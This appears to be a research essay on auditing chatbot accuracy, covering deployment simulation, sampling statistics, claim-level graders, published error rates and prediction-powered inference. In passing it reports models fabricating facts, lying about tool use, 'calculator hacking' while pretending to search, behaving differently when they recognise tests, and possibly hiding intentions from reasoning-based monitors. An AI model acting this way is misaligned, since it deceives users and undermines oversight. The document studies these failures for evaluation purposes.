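| Real-world experience | Claims of first-hand physical experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | Use of the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold and forecast less than half the real rate of fabricated facts. These common categories largely decide the overall score. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the simple guess, and without lies about tools it would have fallen further behind. Williams and colleagues disclose that they had first registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7; correcting the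 mistake made their method look worse.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The users' questions were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay. The replay was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that conversations with one model are a fairly good substitute for conversations with the next.

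The researchers had less opportunity to test the search for new faults. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new fault they knew of in these releases. They found in hindsight that their search would have caught it, but catching one fairly common fault is little evidence that the search would catch others.

Models can often recognise a benchmark as a test and may behave differently as a result. Replayed conversations are also harder to tell apart from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests, it labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests, which often had obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If a model answers more accurately when it recognises a test, a benchmark will overstate its accuracy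 in use. Replaying real conversations should reduce that bias, although the study did not measure the effect on accuracy.

### What does the sample leave out?

A random sample represents only the conversations it is drawn from. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They studied only the Thinking models.

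Business use, coding and some of the more consequential personal questions are therefore underrepresented. If the bakery owner uploads her accounts and asks whether she can afford a second rent, the attachment excludes her conversation, although it could enter the sample if she typed the same figures into the chat. People may also choose temporary chats for subjects they consider private, so the excluded conversations could differ from the rest in topic and error rate.

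The mix of questions also changes over time. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions may explain part of this, but Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts. Even recent conversations can't include requests that users will make only once a new model can handle them.

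Tool use is hard to replay because the results depend on things outside the conversation. An agent may search the web, read files and run programs hundreds of times in one task, and the files and web pages may have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted or leaked data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could look up what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool results and make read-only requests to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with an imitated one and had to pick the real one. When the imitator had none of these aids, GPT-5.4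 chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitator had all of them, GPT-5.4 chose wrongly 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

However, a realistic tool result may still be false. Suppose the model searches for the bakery's permit fee and the imitator generates a plausible figure of $300. If the model repeats that figure, its answer matches the search result but may be wrong. An accuracy audit would need the original result or a fresh search, and a fresh search may return a newer fee than the one that applied when the owner asked.

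### How many replies are enough?

If a fault occurs in a share p of all replies, the chance that it doesn't appear in n randomly drawn replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an auditor reads 100,000 replies and finds no case of a fault, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure for a sample of that size. A fault that occurs at this rate has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in the sample.

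Halving the limit requires doubling the sample. A fault that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes 30 million replies. OpenAI considers the method unsuitable for faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberately trying to provoke the rarest failures.

In their search for new faults, Williams and colleagues assume they will notice a new type only if it occurs at least ten times in the sample, and they allow for up to ten new types. Under these stricter assumptions, a sample of 700,000 gives a limit of 0.00286 percent, almost the same as the simple rule gives for a sample of 100,000.

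The simple rule also holds only if the grader recognises every case it reads. If it recognises a share r of them and never raises a false alarm, a sample of n replies with no flags puts the rate below 3/(r·n). For 100,000 replies, that limit is 0.00375 percent if r is 80 percent and 0.03 percent if r is 10 percent. If the grader can't recognise the fault at all, r is 0 and no sample is large enough. A grader that wrongly flags one sound reply in 1,000 would raise about 100 false flags in this sample, and three real cases would be hard to pick out among them.

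Factual errors are probably much more common than these rare faults, so auditors need far fewer replies to estimate their rate. Suppose a perfect grader finds errors in 10 percent of 1,000 randomly drawn replies. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. With 100,000 replies, the margin is about 0.2 points. But a grader that misses a third of the errors and raises no false alarms would report about 6.7 percent instead of 10, no matter how many replies it reads.

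An auditor can also sample some subjects more heavily than others. If medical questions make up 2 percent of use, a random sample of 1,000 replies contains only about 20 medical ones. She could instead draw 500 medical replies and 500 others, then weight each group by its share of real use. If 20 percent of the medical replies and 5 percent of the others contain an error, the overall rate is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.3 percent. Without the weights, it would appear to be 12.5 percent. Williams and colleagues suggest similar weighted samples for estimating rare faults.

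### Why sampling doesn't settle what is true

Williams and colleagues write that deployment simulation largely turns coverage into "a sample-size problem" and "an auditing problem". A company with enough conversations and computing power can solve the first by drawing enough replies to include all but the rarest faults. It must then recognise the faults in those replies, which remains the harder part for accuracy because the grader has to know what is true.

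The graders in the study mostly avoid this difficulty. A grader can usually recognise a hateful reply from the text alone. For fabricated facts, it compares the reply with the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If the model writes in its reasoning that a court case is invented but cites the case as real in its reply, the grader can flag the reply without looking anything up. But if the model mistakes the invented case for a real one, its reasoning and reply agree, and the error does not fit the definition.

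The category therefore measures a form of dishonesty. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for it in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies, or about 0.3 percent, but the share of replies containing a false statement could be much higher. Like other labels based on written reasoning, this one misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

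For most of the other categories in the table, the grader also compares the reply with something the grader can see, such as the tool results or the work the user asked for. Claims of first-hand physical experience are the simplest factual errors in the list, because a chatbot that says it has tasted the bakery's croissants is always wrong. None of the categories would cover a sincere but wrong forecast that the second shop will break even within 18 months.

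OpenAI writes that its method could forecast any property of a deployed model. That would include accuracy, with little change to the sampling. But comparing the forecast with real use after release would not show whether the grader judged accuracy correctly, because a grader that accepts a popular myth in the replayed conversations will also accept it in the real ones. The forecast and measured error rates could match perfectly while both were far too low.

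A random sample would help auditors study accuracy even before anyone has a reliable grader. An auditor could split a few thousand replies into claims and sort the claims by how they could be checked, as with the ten claims in the reply to the bakery owner. This would give a first estimate of the share of a model's claims that anyone can check, and show which kinds of claims that can't yet be checked are common enough to justify paying experts or waiting for outcomes.

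### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Anyone with API access to a model can replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts that some of the usage studies relied on. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real rates. The mean error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more often were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

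This result is better than one would expect from data this old. The WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with much older models. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample have at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

WildChat works much less well for behaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents. This group has six categories, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, so the public data are weakest for several of the categories closest to accuracy. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest, but that figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold mean error they give for all eight categories of misaligned conduct, which include these six. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, but a separate score designed for rare events also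 showed significantly worse forecasts for the agentic categories.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the mean error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misaligned conduct, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. Outsiders therefore lose much of the evidence about whether a model is concealing uncertainty. Checking whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the model's reasoning in the same way, because the evidence is outside the model.

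Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' chats. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 decide whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. But GPT-5.4 had no answer key, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models.

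### How much can outsiders see inside the companies?

A few outside researchers have studied recent private conversations without reading them. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic states in an appendix that the data included no conversations from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

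The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved handing Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Mistakes in that guidance can be harmful, but the researchers had no way to look for them. They also couldn't check whether Claude had put a conversation in the right category. They had tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on real conversations. Fact-checking would be even harder under these rules, because a fact-checker has to see a claim to check it.

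Users can get around this restriction by donating their histories, as they did for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. An auditor could then read the replies and ask the donors for private facts, such as the terms of the bakery owner's loan, but donors may not be typical users.

Access to activations has been just as limited. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an API, in some cases with the safety filters switched off, as the highest level of technical access for OpenAI's outside testers. An ordinary API doesn't return the activations that a probe needs.

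Even outside evaluators with employee-level access at Anthropic can't draw a sample of real conversations, because customer data is off limits to them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, but that the arrangement is voluntary and the companies set the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had such access by October. The model's architecture is also off limits to them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them.

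OpenAI named four evaluators in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the company, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on the task. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Someone who can run it with their own software can record activations and train a probe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the assignments in more detail.

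| Evaluator at OpenAI | Assignment |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control (six people, four months) |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, for debugging and alignment |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (six weeks) |

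None of these assignments involves measuring how often a model's answers are true. Transluce's assignment, deception, comes closest, but it concerns honesty rather than accuracy. Critics also say the evaluators have too little access even for the questions they do cover. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

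From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. As MINT Research describes them, neither the law nor the code requires anyone to measure factual accuracy. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its safety procedures without checking any of the model's answers to users.

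## How could the sampled answers be graded for accuracy?

After an auditor draws a random sample of replies, someone has to judge which claims in the replies are true. The method depends on how each claim can be checked.

### Splitting replies and searching for evidence

A long reply can be partly true, so most automated graders start by splitting it into short claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model breaks each sentence into claims, a search module retrieves passages about each claim from Wikipedia or the web, and another model uses them to label the claim "supported" or "not supported". The reply's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

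FActScore (Min et al., 2023) used this approach on biographies, but according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), its way of extracting facts doesn't work in other domains. SAFE, a Google system from 2024, covers more subjects by searching the web for each fact. Its developers compared it with paid crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72 percent. The developers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been wrong on about 7 percent of all the facts (24 percent of the 28 percent in dispute). SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

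The score also depends on how the grader splits the text. Suppose a reply has one false sentence and one true one. If the grader turns each sentence into one claim, precision is 50 percent, but if it splits the true sentence into four claims, precision is 80 percent. Splitting can accidentally correct a mistake in the reply. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a model that rewrites a claim about Lanny Flaherty to give his birth date as December 18, 1949. The search confirms the rewritten claim, so the reply gets credit for something it didn't say.

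Later graders leave out statements they can't check. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and *MAD-Fact* (2025) filters out instructions, suggestions and subjective statements before several model "jurors" debate the rest. This is sensible, because no search can confirm a suggestion, but it means the score no longer covers the whole reply. In the reply to the bakery owner, the filter would remove the advice to sign the lease now. If only the claims about the tax rule, the permit and the interest were left, and all three were right, the reply would score 100 percent.

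Other changes reduce the number of searches. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips some searches when the checking model is confident, and reads longer stretches of documents instead of search snippets. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by the person or thing they concern and searches only if the checker has medium or low confidence in at least one claim in the group. A popular myth could therefore pass without a search if the checker has high confidence in it. Probes that read a model's uncertainty can likewise miss false claims in which the model has high confidence.

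Checking claims separately also misses errors in how they are connected. A model might write that a bakery raised its prices and therefore sold more bread. If the grader splits this into "the bakery raised its prices" and "the bakery sold more bread", both claims may be true, but nobody checks whether the higher prices caused the increase in sales. Separate checks also miss misleading emphasis. A reply with three paragraphs on tax deductions and half a sentence on running out of cash can mislead the bakery's owner even if every claim in it is true.

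Omissions are harder still to grade, because precision covers only the claims a reply contains. Some graders also measure recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the target number. A reply with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.90. If K is 30, its recall is 0.60, and the F1 score that combines the two is 0.72. But this recall only counts supported claims, so a reply could reach the target with 30 facts about ovens and never mention that the landlord may want a personal guarantee.

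### Running code, asking experts and waiting

Running a program takes seconds once someone has written the tests, but writing them can take hours. The tests themselves can contain errors. Artificial Analysis runs many AI benchmarks, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a corrected edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. The new edition fixes instructions and test environments so that the scores reflect the agents' ability. Tests also miss bad design, so another benchmark on the list, FrontierCode, grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Checking a formal proof leaves less room for error, but someone must first translate the claim into formal language, and few claims in ordinary replies are worth that effort.

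Experts can judge a whole reply, including what it leaves out. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote the checklists and a model grades each reply against them. In 2025, OpenAI found that the grading model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This method needs experts mainly at the start, so grading a new model takes little extra time. But a checklist can reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a requirement.

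OpenAI now subtracts points for length on HealthBench. On the version for clinicians, it takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on that model's tests, gives an average reply length of 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowers the model's score from 57.2 to 51.8. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 after the deduction and considers the original HealthBench close to the point where noise hides further progress.

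A checklist can also miss false statements that none of its items cover. Artificial Analysis addresses this in its test of legal work by comparing each finished document with its sources. A document that satisfies the whole checklist still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

Waiting for outcomes costs little per claim, but the delay can be long. One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was accurate, so an auditor has to group such forecasts. If a model's 70 percent forecasts are accurate, 140 of 200 such events should happen, give or take 13. The auditor also has to find out what happened in nearly all the cases, because missing outcomes can bias the result. Suppose 60 of 100 new shops break even, and 90 percent of their owners answer a follow-up survey, while only 45 percent of the other owners do. The auditor gets 54 reports of success and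 18 of failure, so the success rate appears to be 75 percent instead of 60.

### What error rates do developers publish?

The most useful published figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had four models with web browsing answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access then extracted the claims from the answers and checked them for errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the values.

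| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

If the claim percentages pool all replies, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three replies. But fewer than one reply in 20 contained a major error, so many of the errors were probably minor.

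OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as earlier models, or slightly better, on such prompts. With browsing, fewer than 1 percent of its claims had an error in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These areas cover some of the advice a bakery owner might want, though the grader could count only the errors it recognised.

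Several later cards use harder conversations instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses three sets: real conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The same kind of model grader, with web access, checked the replies. OpenAI states that the results don't reflect how common errors are in production. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra uses flagged conversations and reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made. It includes the same warning.

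Flagged conversations help developers check whether they have fixed known faults, but they are a biased measure of accuracy because they over-represent errors that users can notice. For example, the bakery owner might flag a wrong address for the permit office, but she cannot recognise a bad break-even forecast when she reads it.

The results also depend on whether graders measure errors per claim or per reply. OpenAI reported that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3 percent less often because it made more claims per reply. In a hypothetical case, if a model makes 10 claims per reply and 10 percent are wrong, about 65 percent of its replies contain an error, assuming errors occur independently. If its successor makes 13 claims per reply and 7.7 percent are wrong, the share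 is still about 65 percent.

### How far can a model grader be trusted?

To validate its grader for GPT-5, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. That is a reason to prefer the grader to those people, but it doesn't show how often the grader is wrong.

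The 75 percent agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates in the table. The grader and the people disagree about a claim when only one of them flags it. If the grader flagged at least as many claims as the people did, 25 percent disagreement means that it flagged at least 12.5 percent of the claims. It flagged only 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims. The validation claims therefore probably contained more errors than that model's usual output, unless the people flagged far more claims than the grader or the comparison counted differences in the degree of error as disagreements.

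Overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader's quality when error rates are low. If 4.5 percent of claims are false, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect judge 95.5 percent of the time. To apply the correction described earlier, an auditor needs the grader's recall and false positive rate. If the grader catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 2 percent of true ones, a measured error rate of 4.5 percent means a true error rate of about 3.2 percent. If it catches half of the false claims and flags no true ones, the same measured rate means a true error rate of 9 percent.

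Agreement with human preferences can't show how well a language model judges facts, because preferences depend on taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model chose the better of two chatbot replies and matched the human choice 68.34 percent of the time on a public collection of preferences. People have different tastes, so not all of the mismatches were mistakes by the model.

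Removing identifying details to protect users' privacy can cause further grading errors. The GPT-5.5 card reports a possible increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing these details made some correct replies look fabricated. If a placeholder replaces the name of a user's landlord, for example, the grader can't tell whether the reply repeated the name correctly.

### What do the public question sets measure?

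Benchmarks with answer keys avoid much of this uncertainty because the grader only has to compare a short reply with the right answer. SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from SimpleQA, works this way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, the best result among the models compared.

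The FACTS suite, also from Google, combines four tests: answering from a supplied text, answering about images, recalling facts without help, and using a search engine. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models tested, 68.8 percent. Models generally scored lowest on images. Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when using search and 35 percent fewer when answering from memory.

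AA-Omniscience also measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The overall score is on a scale from −100 to 100. The questions cover subjects including business, law, health and software engineering, and Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of them, a tenth of the set, at launch. The October 2026 edition drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than before.

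Gemini 4 Carbon leads that edition with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but its net score is 22 points lower, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It is easy to mistake for the percentage of the model's answers that are false. Carbon's rate is 11 percent, which, together with its net score of 54, implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its rate is about 69 percent.

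These tests are useful for comparing models' knowledge and caution. But their questions are often deliberately hard, so rates of 22 percent on AA-Omniscience and 4.5 percent on ChatGPT prompts can both be correct, even for the same model.

### How can an unvalidated probe help?

Human labels are expensive, while a probe can score millions of claims for little money. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can combine the labels with the probe's scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies the method to AI evaluation, usually with a model grader's judgements in place of a probe's scores.

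Suppose an auditor draws n claims at random and has people label them, with y = 1 for a false claim and y = 0 for a true one. The probe gives each of these claims a score s, and it also scores N other claims drawn from the same population. The estimated error rate is

estimate = mean of y + λ × (mean of s on the N unlabelled claims − mean of s on the n labelled claims)

The number λ sets how much weight the probe gets. Suppose people find that 10 percent of 1,000 labelled claims are false. The probe's average score is 0.15 on those claims and 0.14 on 100,000 others. The labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly more doubtful claims than usual, so the estimate should be a little lower than 10 percent. With λ = 0.6, it is 0.10 + 0.6 × (0.14 − 0.15) = 0.094, or 9.4 percent.

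The probe's scores don't have to be right on average. If the probe adds 0.3 to every score, both groups' averages rise by 0.3 and the difference between them stays the same. More generally, both groups of claims are drawn at random from the same population, so their average scores have the same expected value, however bad the probe is. For a fixed λ, the correction is therefore zero on average, and the estimate has the same expected value as one based on the labels alone.

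A good probe makes the estimate more precise. With the best λ and many more unlabelled claims than labelled ones, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(π(1 − π)(1 − ρ²)/n)

where π is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels. With 1,000 labels, an error rate of 10 percent and no probe, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, as before. A correlation of 0.6 multiplies it by √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, which gives about 1.5 points. Without the probe, that precision would take about 1,560 labels.

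A correlation of 0.6 is high for a rare error. A detector that either flags a claim or doesn't, with the 72 percent recall and 10 percent false positive rate discussed earlier, has a correlation of about 0.50 with the labels when 10 percent of claims are false. It would cut the margin to 1.6 points. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the best λ is zero and the margin doesn't improve. If the auditor used λ = 1 with such a probe, and its scores varied as much as the labels, the margin would grow to 2.6 points. An extension of the method called PPI++ therefore chooses λ from the data. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate can introduce a small bias, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

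Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that methods of this kind can at most halve the number of true labels needed if the grading model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This is a problem for tests of the newest models, because a more accurate grader may not exist.

The auditor must also randomly choose which claims to label. If she labels only the claims that the probe flags as likely errors, her estimate of the error rate will be too high, and the simple formula won't correct it. Some newer methods let her use the probe's scores to choose claims, provided the calculation accounts for this.

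The estimate covers only claims that could have been in the labelled sample. If nobody can label claims about a user's savings or the distant future, the correction can't account for the probe's errors on them. Any mistakes in the labels also carry over into the estimate, and scoring more unlabelled claims with the probe doesn't correct them.

### An audit of one month's traffic

Suppose an auditor has permission to study a month of a chatbot's conversations. She draws 100,000 replies at random, and a language model splits them into 800,000 claims. The model also sorts the claims by task and by how someone could check them, and she corrects a sample of this sorting by hand. She then draws claims at random from each group for labelling. These numbers are invented.

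| Task and kind of claim | Share of claims | Who checks | Labels | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information seeking: look-up or calculation | 25% | Researcher with web access | 1,000 | 6% ± 1.5 |
| Coding: can be run | 15% | Programmer who writes and runs tests | 800 | 8% ± 1.9 |
| Practical guidance: look-up or calculation | 15% | Researcher with web access, plus a probe | 1,000 | 10% ± 1.5 |
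| Practical guidance and writing: expert judgement | 10% | Two experts per claim | 400 | 15% ± 3.5 |
| All tasks: forecasts | 10% | Nobody until the outcomes are known | 0 | Unmeasured |
| All tasks: private facts | 15% | Nobody without the users' records | 0 | Unmeasured |
| All tasks: no agreed standard | 10% | Nobody | 0 | Not applicable |

The 3,200 labels take about 930 hours, at 10 minutes per look-up, 15 minutes per coding claim and half an hour for each expert. The probe narrows the margin in the third row from 1.9 to 1.5 points, as in the earlier example. She could also use it in the other labelled rows, but she would first have to estimate its correlation with the labels separately for each row, because a probe that works on tax rules may be useless on code.

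The margins cover only random sampling error, and they are calculated as if every claim were independent. Claims from the same reply often share a mistake. If the 1,000 look-ups came from 200 replies with five claims each, and the correlation between errors in the same reply were 0.2, the margin would be about a third wider. She can limit this widening by spreading the look-ups over many replies. To measure mistakes in the labels, she has a second researcher check 200 of the look-ups without seeing the first answers, and a specialist settles the disagreements. This won't catch cases where both researchers make the same mistake.

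Checking single claims would miss omissions, so she asks experts to judge 200 whole replies that give practical guidance. Before reading each reply, the experts see only the conversation that led to it and write down what a good answer would have to mention. If 30 of the 200 replies leave out something important, she reports an omission rate of 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points, separately from the rate of false claims.

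The four measured groups, weighted by their share of the traffic, have an error rate of 8.8 percent, with a margin of about 1 point. She reports that rate together with the 65 percent of claims it covers. Calling it the chatbot's error rate would be misleading, because another 25 percent of the claims are true or false but unlabeled. If she leaves out the claims with no agreed standard and assumes nothing about the unlabeled ones, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 66 to 94 percent, even before accounting for sampling error.

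In the bakery owner's reply, the tax rule, the food permit and the interest would belong to the group with a 10 percent error rate. The typical rent and the shared kitchen would go to the experts. The break-even date and the cash to cover both rents would be in the rows marked "Unmeasured".
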